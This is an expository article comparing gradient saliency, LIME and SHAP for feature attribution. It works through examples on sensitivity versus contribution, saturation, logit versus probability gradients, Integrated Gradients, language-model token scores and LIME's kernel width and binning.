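# Local linear surrogates, Shapley-value attribution and gradient saliency compared

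## What a feature's score can mean

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by giving each input a number. For example, if a bank's model turns down a loan application, the method might return income +0.12, late payments −0.31 and age +0.02. Three well-known families of methods produce such lists. Gradient saliency takes the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple linear model to the predictions around the case being explained. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. The lists look alike, but their numbers can stand for different quantities, so two methods may give different scores for the same prediction without either being wrong.

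### One model, one number, one prediction

These methods treat a model as a function f that takes in features and returns one number. For a model of house prices, the number is the price. A classifier returns a score for every class, so the user has to pick a class and then choose between its probability and its logit, the raw score from which the classifier calculates the probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the logit of an image classifier, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, uses the probability. Two people explaining the same network may therefore be explaining different functions, even if they use the same method.

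Attribution methods explain a model after training ("post hoc") without changing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes attribution from interpretability and causal analysis. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, the extent to which a person can predict or audit its behaviour from its structure alone. Causal analysis examines how a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. A high score for blood pressure in a model of heart disease describes how the model used the recorded value, and is not by itself evidence that lowering a patient's blood pressure would lower their risk.

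A few terms recur in all three families. A *feature* is anything the explanation scores, and it may differ from the model's input. For example, a text classifier may take long vectors of numbers that encode each word, while the explanation scores the words. An *attribution*, in the broad sense, is the number a method gives one feature for one prediction. The *gradient* of f at an input x, written ∇f(x), is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output rises as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. A *reference input*, which many papers call a baseline, represents the absence of a feature and may be a single input or a distribution of inputs. A *mask* is a string of ones and zeros, where a one keeps a feature's actual value and a zero replaces it with the reference value. The set of features a mask keeps is called a *coalition*, a term from game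 theory. A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, while a *global* one concerns the model's behaviour over all its inputs.

| Term | Table of house prices | Photograph | Film review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | floor area | a pixel, or a patch of similar pixels | a word |
| Gradient | dollars of price per extra square metre | change in the "dog" logit as one pixel brightens slightly | change in the "positive" logit as the numbers encoding a word shift slightly |
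| Reference input | the average house | an all-grey or blurred picture | the review with every word deleted |
| Mask | 1 0 1: keep area and age, set bathrooms to the average | keep the dog's head, grey out the rest | keep "not" and "good", delete the rest |
| Local explanation | why the model puts this house at $410,000 | which pixels of this photograph drive its "dog" score | which words make this review "positive" |
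| Global explanation | which columns matter across all houses | a synthetic image that maximises the "dog" score | which words matter across all reviews |

An example from chemistry shows why a local score can be useful. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. Their data covered 6,512 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures. One substructure was the epoxide, a small reactive ring that tends to make molecules mutagenic. For almost all the epoxide-containing compounds in their comparison group of non-steroids, the gradient was positive, meaning that more epoxide raised the predicted risk. For almost all the steroids that contained an epoxide, it was slightly negative. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this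 effect, but the classifier had not been given this information. A global ranking would list epoxides among the dangerous substructures, which is correct on average but wrong for steroids.

### Sensitivity and contribution

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with a simple linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments. Every dollar in the first becomes $1.05, and every dollar in the second becomes $10. These rates are also the gradients, so the gradient correctly ranks the second investment as the better place for the next dollar. But suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The model then predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. (The paper mistakenly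 prints $1,000 for the last figure; its own total requires $10,000.) Ranked by contribution to the prediction, the first investment is now ahead, even though the model has no noise or nonlinearity.

The slope is the feature's *sensitivity*, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. The $105,000 is the feature's *contribution*, which is its share of the difference between the prediction and the output at a reference input, here a person who has invested nothing. Sensitivity matters when deciding what to change, and contribution matters when explaining the current prediction.

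Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* that sensitivities and contributions have different units. A sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input (dollars per square metre), while a contribution is in units of output (dollars). If someone records floor area in square feet instead of square metres, its sensitivity falls by a factor of almost 11, but its contribution doesn't change. This makes ranking features by raw sensitivity hard to defend unless they share a scale, as pixels do.

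A feature's contribution also depends on the reference input. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) explain the value of the function 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 at x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 1/3, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slopes are 2 and −3, but the contributions measured against the average input are 1 and −1. These cancel out even though the second feature has the steeper slope, so the prediction equals the average prediction of 4.

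Mamalakis and colleagues give a more extreme example, the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point where both features are zero and the output is 1. The slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so by sensitivity only x₁ matters. But they credit the whole output to x₂, because sin(0) is 0 and cos(0) is 1. This attribution implicitly compares the point with a reference where both terms are zero, such as x₁ = 0, x₂ = π/2. If the reference were (0, 0) itself, there would be no difference in output to divide between the features, and both contributions would be zero.

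In practice, the choice of reference can determine what the explanation is about. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mamalakis's group later explained a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. Three references gave different maps of scores, all defensible. With a reference of 0°C everywhere, the high scores spread over the tropics and subtropics, where the sun heats the planet most. With the 1850–1880 average, the land and midlatitude oceans stood out, because the comparison was now with the pre-industrial climate. With the slightly warmer year 2025, the scores for 2022 were small everywhere. Only the plain gradient needs no reference, as Higgs and colleagues note, because it describes the network's response at one point and does not divide the output among the inputs.

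The drawback of this independence is that the gradient can miss a feature's contribution where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the feature is above 1, the slope is zero, so the gradient method gives the network's only feature a score of zero, even though the output would be 0 without it. That score is absurd as a measure of contribution but correct as a measure of sensitivity, because a small change in the feature doesn't change the output.

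The paper calls the rule that the gradient breaks here "Sensitivity(a)", although in the terms above the rule concerns contribution. It requires that when an input and its reference differ in only one feature and have different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero score. Such confusing terms are common in the field. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local attribution" and contribution "global attribution", though both concern single predictions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe their method as based on sensitivity analysis, but it computes contributions. Higgs and colleagues use "attribution" only for contributions.

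In general, one score cannot measure both a feature's local sensitivity and its contribution relative to a reference. Many neural networks are exactly linear within small regions of inputs. Within such a region, the gradient is constant, but the contributions change with the input's distance from the reference. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map, meaning one score per feature, can satisfy even weak forms of both notions. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that researchers should compare the two kinds of scores separately.

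Higgs and colleagues measured how much the two kinds of score can differ on one network. They trained it to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard model of chaos, and its forecasts were almost perfect. They then scored its inputs at 500 points, once with the plain gradient and once with methods that weight the response by the input's own value, which turns a sensitivity into a rough contribution. The correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.08 and 0.02, and it rose to at most 0.35 when they ignored the signs.

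Because the equations are known, the same team could also calculate what each kind of score should be without using the network. The sizes of a method's scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the calculated values for its own kind and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with those for another kind (leaving aside one variant that discards negative evidence). So agreement was low because the methods measured different quantities, though each measured its own well. The test covered only three variables and one system, and a network with thousands of pixels as input may give other figures.

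### The order in which the families appeared

Both questions appear in the first papers. Baehrens and colleagues posted their paper in December 2009 and published it in a journal in 2010. They proposed the gradient of the class probability as an explanation for any classifier. They described it as showing the influence of *moving* a data point a little, and contrasted it with work from 2008 in which Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko *left out* sets of features and recorded the change in the prediction. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to deep image networks, where one backward pass yields a score for every pixel.

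Štrumbelj and Kononenko meanwhile used the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley had devised in 1953 to share out the winnings of a cooperative game. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) applies it to single predictions of classifiers, and their 2013 paper, which appeared in the journal's 2014 volume, also covers regression models. From the outset, they wanted to measure a feature's contribution, meaning the difference between what the feature's value adds and what the feature could be expected to add.

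Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 to help people decide whether to trust a model, and designed it to work on any model without access to its internals. In one of their examples, a classifier sorts newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one message gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. LIME's features are words and image patches that a mask keeps or removes, so a score concerns whether a feature is present, which makes it closer to a measure of contribution than of sensitivity. However, the fitting doesn't force the scores to add up to the prediction.

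SHAP came last. A short 2016 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, extended Štrumbelj and Kononenko's approach to cover several newer methods. The full version, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), shows that six existing methods share one form, a constant plus one number for each feature that the mask keeps. The six are LIME, two methods for neural networks and three earlier uses of the Shapley value. Plain gradients are not among them. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Shapley values became widely used in machine learning only after this paper and its accompanying Python library.

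People came to use the three families interchangeably largely because each produces one number per feature, which fits the same bar chart or heatmap whatever the number means. Lundberg and Lee then described LIME and Shapley values in a common form, and people grouped saliency with them because a gradient multiplied by the input's value can look like a contribution.

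## Gradient saliency: the derivative of the output with respect to each feature

Gradient saliency is the simplest of the three families because it needs no sampling and no fitted surrogate model, only derivatives that neural network training software can already compute. Simonyan and colleagues displayed these derivatives as an image called a saliency map, and many later gradient methods modify their procedure.

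### From a class score to a saliency map

The starting point is a linear classifier. Suppose an image I is a long list of pixel values, and the logit of the chosen class is S(I) = w · I + b, with one weight in w for each pixel value and a constant b. The size of a weight then shows how much its pixel matters to the class. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it, namely its first-order Taylor expansion:

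S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The weights are now the gradient, and they differ from image to image. The saliency map takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class, usually the one with the highest logit.
2. Calculate the derivative of that logit with respect to every pixel value by backpropagation, a single backward pass that applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input.
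3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Keep the largest of the three values for each pixel, since a colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue channel. Derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 give a score of 0.7.

A small change to a high-scoring pixel changes the logit a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network had been trained on image labels but not object locations. They took the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map as a sample of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as a sample of the background's, and a standard segmentation program used these samples to outline the object. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. The maps therefore contain information about where the object is, although the segmentation program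 also contributed to the result, and a map can highlight the object without matching what the network computes.

The method requires access to the network's internals, so it can't explain a model that users can only query. It also requires a function with useful derivatives. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z, have a derivative at almost every input, but a decision tree's output is constant between jumps, so its derivative there is zero. The linear approximation is also reliable only for very small changes around I₀, whereas someone who asks why a photograph was classified as a dog usually has larger changes in mind, such as removing the ears.

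The absolute value in step 3 discards the sign, so evidence for the class and evidence against it look the same. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods for this reason. According to *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), whether the loss matters depends on the data. Handwritten digits in the MNIST collection are always white on black, so a positive derivative is a positive signal for the digit. In ordinary photographs, the derivatives may be positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one. Taking the absolute value gave clearer pictures for such photographs.

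A few pixels often have far larger derivatives than the rest, so the map may be almost entirely black unless the scores are capped. Smilkov and colleagues advise capping them at about the 99th percentile. The display therefore also hides the scale, and two equally bright maps can represent very different slopes. The scores also lack completeness, meaning that they do not necessarily sum to the difference between the prediction and the reference output.

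### Saturation

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gradient is 0, but replacing x with 0 changes the output by 1. This is called saturation, and it happens here because the output rises until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 doesn't reflect the feature's effect.

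*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two features. When both are 0, a hidden ReLU has the value 2 and the network's output is 0.5. When both are −1, the ReLU is off and the output is 0.1. Both gradients are then zero, although the two features together have lowered the output by 0.4. The same problem affects units with S-shaped response curves, which are nearly flat at both ends. These units often act as gates in recurrent networks, where a fully open or fully closed gate can matter a lot.

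### Why the maps look noisy

Saliency maps of deep networks tend to look like scattered dots that only roughly follow the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the derivative fluctuates with tiny changes to the input. They took an image that a trained network classified correctly and gradually changed it into a copy that people could not tell from the original. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

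A mathematical result on untrained networks supports the same conclusion. In a ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over the paths from input to output on which every unit is active. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, consider pairs of inputs for which half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Half of one input's active units are then also active for the other, so each extra layer halves the fraction of paths the two inputs share. The correlation between their gradients is 1/2ᴸ for L layers, which is already below 0.001 at ten layers. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, greatly slow this decline. With suitable rescaling, the predicted correlation in a 100-layer network with skip connections is still 0.7. However, the proof covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi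 and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training.

Alternatively, the scattered pixels may really be important to the network. Smilkov and colleagues could not rule this out in 2017, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open. Either way, the gradient correctly measures sensitivity at the exact input, but it is unclear how useful that measurement is if an indistinguishable image would give a different one.

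### Logits and probabilities

The slopes also depend on whether the explained output is a logit or a probability. A classifier turns its logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how the two gradients are related. For a class c with probability p, their formula rearranges to:

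∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × (∂z_c/∂x − average of ∂zᵢ/∂x over the other classes)

The average weights each of the other classes by its probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the probability gradient nearly vanishes for confident predictions. Every feature shares this factor, so it doesn't change their ranking within one image, but it makes slopes hard to compare between images. Using the log probability doesn't solve this, because its gradient still has the factor 1 − p. *GAUGE* (2026), a method that scores pieces of evidence in classifiers with several types of input, uses the logit for this reason.

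The subtraction in the brackets does change the ranking. In a network with only two classes, "cat" and "dog", a patch of fur that raises both logits equally is prominent in the logit map for "cat" but absent from the probability map. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer. Grad-CAM's probability heatmap is a weighted sum of the differences between the chosen class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes.

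Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more serious problem for logit gradients. Take a classifier with two features, a and b, and the logits z₁ = 2a and z₂ = 0. The gradient of z₁ is 2 for a and 0 for b. Now add 100b to both logits. The gradient of z₁ becomes 2 for a and 100 for b, so b looks by far the more important feature. But the probability of class 1 is

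e^(2a + 100b) / (e^(2a + 100b) + e^(100b)) = e^(2a) / (e^(2a) + 1)

because the factor e^(100b) cancels. The new classifier makes exactly the same predictions as the old one, and b has no effect on any of them. The same works for any function g(x) added to every logit: the logit gradients change by ∇g, while the probabilities and their gradients stay the same. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so nothing in it determines g.

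*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applied this idea to VGG19, an image classifier. The altered network kept its predictions, but its logit heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner of the image for every class. The heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

This makes it puzzling that the logit maps of ordinary networks look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as an implicit model of what images of its class look like, so its gradient points towards more typical images of the class. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on small photographs from 100 classes, with an extra penalty that brought the implicit model closer to the real data. The gradients became more structured and worked better as explanations, while making the implicit model worse had the opposite effect. The penalty reduced accuracy from 78.0% to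 72.2%. If they are right, a logit map partly shows what makes the image typical of its class, which may not be what separates it from other classes.

Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general, but logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. The experimental evidence partly favours logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the results of gradient methods fluctuated depending on which was used, and that logits located the relevant region better. Shrikumar and colleagues propose a normalisation that amounts to subtracting the average of all the logits from each one. This cancels any g(x) common to the logits and avoids the softmax, which can flatten the slope. However, it compares each class with all the others equally, including implausible ones.

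### Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

Three modifications of the plain gradient are in wide use. **Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were zero. It keeps the sign and has the units of a contribution. It is exact in a linear model, so it gives the $105,000 and $10,000 in the investment example. In other models, it assumes that the slope at the input stays the same all the way to zero. In the saturation example, it gives 2 × 0 = 0, which is no better than the plain gradient.

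Shrikumar and colleagues saw a failure of this kind in a network trained to recognise 200-base DNA sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA altogether. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity at a reference input, found both patterns.

Multiplying by the input also makes the scores depend on which value is encoded as zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is 0, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that compute the same function of a handwritten digit, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients are identical, but gradient times input gives different maps. Gradient-times-input maps tend to look sharper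 than plain gradients, though some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself.

**SmoothGrad** addresses the noise. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)]

Each ε is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps barely changed beyond 50 samples. On 200 randomly chosen images, SmoothGrad gave consistently more coherent maps than the plain gradient. But they judged coherence by eye, which is weak evidence because some saliency methods produce similar maps even after the network's weights are randomised.

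SmoothGrad's average gradient is still a slope, but over a wider neighbourhood. With many samples, it equals the slope of a linear surrogate fitted to the model's outputs at the same noisy inputs. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, so SmoothGrad's score at x = 2 is the share of noisy copies that fall below 1. With σ = 0.2, that share is less than one in a million. With σ = 1, it is 16%, but the noise is then half as large as the input.

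**Integrated Gradients**, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addresses saturation. It moves in a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the saturation example with x′ = 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). With several features, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′) for networks of the usual kinds, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the method satisfies completeness. The method also corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley rule for sharing costs, a continuous value from game theory.

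Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. The paper reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and recommends checking the sum and adding points if it is off. A highly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000 points. The method therefore takes tens to hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient. The score also depends on the reference. If x′ were 1 in the example, the score would be 0, because f(1) is already 1.

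Completeness lets the user add scores together. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the paper attributes 46% of one prediction to bonded pairs of atoms and −3% to all other pairs. The scores also exposed a fault in a related network. Several atoms in a molecule had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours, because the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

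| Method | Score at x = 2 in the saturation example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | sensitivity at the input |
| SmoothGrad | about 0 (σ = 0.2) or 0.16 (σ = 1) | average sensitivity near the input |
| Gradient times input | 0 | contribution relative to zero, exact only if the model is linear |
| Integrated Gradients, x′ = 0 | 1 | contribution relative to x′, with completeness |

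Multiplying by a distance turns a sensitivity into a contribution, and averaging along the whole line keeps the total correct when the slope varies. SmoothGrad does neither, so it still measures sensitivity. It can also smooth the maps of the other methods, and Smilkov and colleagues combined it with Integrated Gradients.

### Gradients in language models

A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens can't vary continuously, so the output has no derivative with respect to them. Gradient saliency instead uses each token's embedding, the long list of numbers into which the model first converts it. This gives a derivative for each number in the embedding, and the method has to reduce these to one score per token.

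One option is to use the length (norm) of the list. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this norm is proportional to the largest change in the output that a small shift of fixed size in the embedding could cause. It measures sensitivity but has no sign, and one backward pass computes it for every token. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.2 predicted that a person was "liberal" mainly because of the word "Columbia", and "conservative" because of "the South".

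The other option is gradient times input, which multiplies each number in the embedding by its derivative and adds up the results. This keeps the sign and estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros. An all-zero embedding does not correspond to any word, but *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses it as the reference for text, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The points between zero and a real embedding are generally not words either, so Integrated Gradients averages slopes at inputs that no text could produce.

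Gradient saliency also requires choosing which output to differentiate, since a language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When a translation has many acceptable wordings, explaining the logit of one next word is somewhat arbitrary, so Liu and colleagues look at the whole distribution. The size of the change in this distribution is zero at the actual input and can only grow from there, so its gradient at that point is also zero. Their Fisher Scope therefore uses the curvature, still with a single backward pass, and their Temperature Scope explains the model's confidence. In tests that removed tokens from the prompts of six models, these two variants beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

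When a model writes out its reasoning, the prompt affects the answer partly through the intermediate steps. The gradient of the answer with respect to the prompt treats those steps as fixed, so it misses this indirect influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the influence through the generated tokens. Building on each of five attribution methods, this approach gave more faithful scores in all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average.

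Gradient size may also partly reflect a token's position. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) found the largest gradients at the first token in Qwen, Llama and GLM models. These were gradients of the training loss inside the network, not saliency scores, but they suggest that ranking tokens by gradient norm could favour the first token regardless of its meaning.

Comparisons of gradient methods on language models have not produced a clear winner. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects a flaw in an earlier test, which kept each word with a probability equal to its score. Methods with higher average scores kept more of the text and so could look better. After the correction, no method dominated on Llama and Mistral models when the test was whether the highest-scoring words were enough to preserve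 the output. *DMDIntel* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that Integrated Gradients picked out explicit slurs in hate speech but missed the surrounding words that gave context. Removing the words it picked still sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy, so they did matter to the model.

Some recent systems feed gradient scores into another computation instead of showing them to people. *ABLE* (2026) collects gradient-times-input scores on a fixed set of questions and uses them as a fingerprint for comparing language models. *GRAIL* (2026) multiplies gradients by activations during reinforcement learning and uses the results to reweight the training objective, leaving the reward unchanged.

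## LIME: fitting a linear model around one input

Unlike gradient saliency, LIME needs only a model's outputs. It alters the input in many random ways, records the model's prediction for each altered copy, and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the attributions. The attributions depend on the explained model and on several settings, most of all how much weight the fit gives to copies that differ a lot from the original.

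### The algorithm

Ribeiro and colleagues call the list of words or image patches that LIME scores the *interpretable representation* of the input. The patches are superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that look alike. LIME turns each mask back into an input for the model by deleting the words or greying out the patches that the mask omits.

An explanation takes six steps:

1. Draw a random mask z′. LIME first draws how many parts to keep and then which ones, so both light and heavy alterations occur.
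2. Build the altered input z and run the model on it to get f(z), usually the probability of the chosen class.
3. Calculate a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the original input x and the altered one, and σ is the kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images.
4. Repeat the first three steps N times.
5. Choose K features with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty for large coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero.
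6. Fit the surrogate g to those K features by weighted least squares, which means minimising the sum of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² over all N samples.

LIME limits the explanation to K features because readers cannot make sense of hundreds of weights. Finding the best K exactly would mean trying every possible set, so LIME uses the Lasso to approximate the choice. With a heavy penalty, every coefficient is zero, and as the penalty falls, features enter the model until there are K of them. The penalty also shrinks the selected features' coefficients, so the last step refits them without it.

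Step 2 takes nearly all the running time. In 2016, with N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest with 1,000 trees. Explaining a prediction by Inception, a large image network of the time, took about 10 minutes.

### A fit by hand

Take the function f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at the input (1, 1), with 0 as the reference value for both features. Either feature alone brings the output to its maximum of 1. There are only four masks, so the fit can use all of them instead of a random sample. The original input has weight 1, and each feature that a mask removes halves the weight. If D is the Euclidean distance between a mask and the original input's mask, D² is the number of removed features, and these weights correspond to a kernel width of about 1.2.

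The two features play the same role, so they get the same coefficient w. With an intercept b, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − b − 2w)² + ½(1 − b − w)² + ½(1 − b − w)² + ¼(0 − b)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to b and w to zero gives two equations:

2 − (9/4)b − 3w = 0

3 − 3b − 5w = 0

The solution is b = 4/9 and w = 1/3.

| Mask | Weight | Output of f | Surrogate's prediction | Error (f minus surrogate) |
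|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 10/9 | −1/9 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 7/9 | 2/9 |
| 0 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 7/9 | 2/9 |
| 0 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 4/9 | −4/9 |

The two attributions add up to 2/3, but the output differs from the reference output by 1, so completeness fails. The surrogate is also wrong at the input it is meant to explain, where it predicts 10/9, a value that f never reaches. Least squares does not force the line through that point. The original input has the largest single weight, but the other three masks have a combined weight of 5/4 and pull the line away from it. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee derived a different kernel that makes the same regression return Shapley values, which restores completeness.

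### What the kernel width does

Changing the width in this example changes the attributions, even though the function, the input and the masks stay the same:

| Kernel width σ | Weight of a mask that removes one feature | Each coefficient | Intercept | Surrogate's prediction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

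Removing x₁ changes nothing if x₂ is present and lowers the output by 1 if x₂ is absent. The coefficient is a weighted average of these two effects, 0 and 1, and the kernel width sets the weights. A narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to masks that keep nearly everything, so the coefficient approaches the leave-one-out score, which is 0. An unlimited width weights both cases equally and gives 1/2. Neither is the correct width, because they measure different properties of the same function.

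*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives LIME's default width for tabular data as ¾√n, where n is the number of features. This default neighbourhood is not very local, because with distances measured between masks, the formula in step 3 gives a weight of exp(−16/9), or about 0.17, to a sample in which every feature has changed, for any n.

### Bins for numerical features

Words and image patches are easier to describe as present or absent than a floor area of 104 square metres. The common version of LIME for tables therefore divides each numerical column into bins. According to its documentation, the LIME package uses quartiles by default, so each bin holds a quarter of the training data. For a categorical column, such as the type of heating, the package samples values in proportion to their frequency in the training data and records a one when the sampled value matches the value in the explained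 input.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe how LIME handles numerical features. For each sample and each column, LIME picks a bin at random and draws a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges. It runs the model on these values, but the surrogate's input for each column is one if the value fell into the same bin as the explained input and zero if it did not. If the explained house has a floor area in the bin from 90 to 120 square metres, a floor-area coefficient of $20,000 compares houses in that bin with houses outside it, and is not a price per square metre.

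To find out what such a coefficient measures, Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the exact value for a linear model, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b. They assumed normally distributed samples and left out the Lasso and any other penalty. As the number of samples grows, the coefficient of feature j settles at a value that rearranges to

βⱼ = aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the input's bin − average of xⱼ outside it)

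where both averages use the kernel weights. The slope aⱼ is the gradient, so a feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, as it should. But the factor in brackets differs from feature to feature. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that have no effect, the coefficients at the explained input were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep.

The factor can also be negative. Suppose price rises with floor area and the house is in the smallest quarter. The average area inside its bin is then lower than outside, so floor area gets a negative coefficient. The negative sign makes sense if the coefficient is a contribution, because the house is cheap partly because it is small, but it would be wrong for a sensitivity. Tabular LIME's coefficients are therefore closer to contributions, with the samples outside the bin as the reference.

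Worse, the factor can be zero. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data and equals 0.5 in the input being explained, which puts it in the quartile bin from 0 to 0.67. The kernel-weighted samples centre on a point between the training mean and the input, and the kernel width determines where. With Garreau and von Luxburg's kernel, exp(−D²/2ν²), that point is the middle of the bin when the width ν is about 0.69. The feature's average inside the bin then equals its average outside, and the feature disappears from the explanation however steep its slope is. With a wider kernel, the coefficient has the same sign as the slope, and with a narrower one it has the opposite sign. Garreau and von Luxburg lowered the width from 1 to 0.53 in their own example, which removed x₂ from the explanation of 10x₁ − 10x₂ but left x₁ in place.

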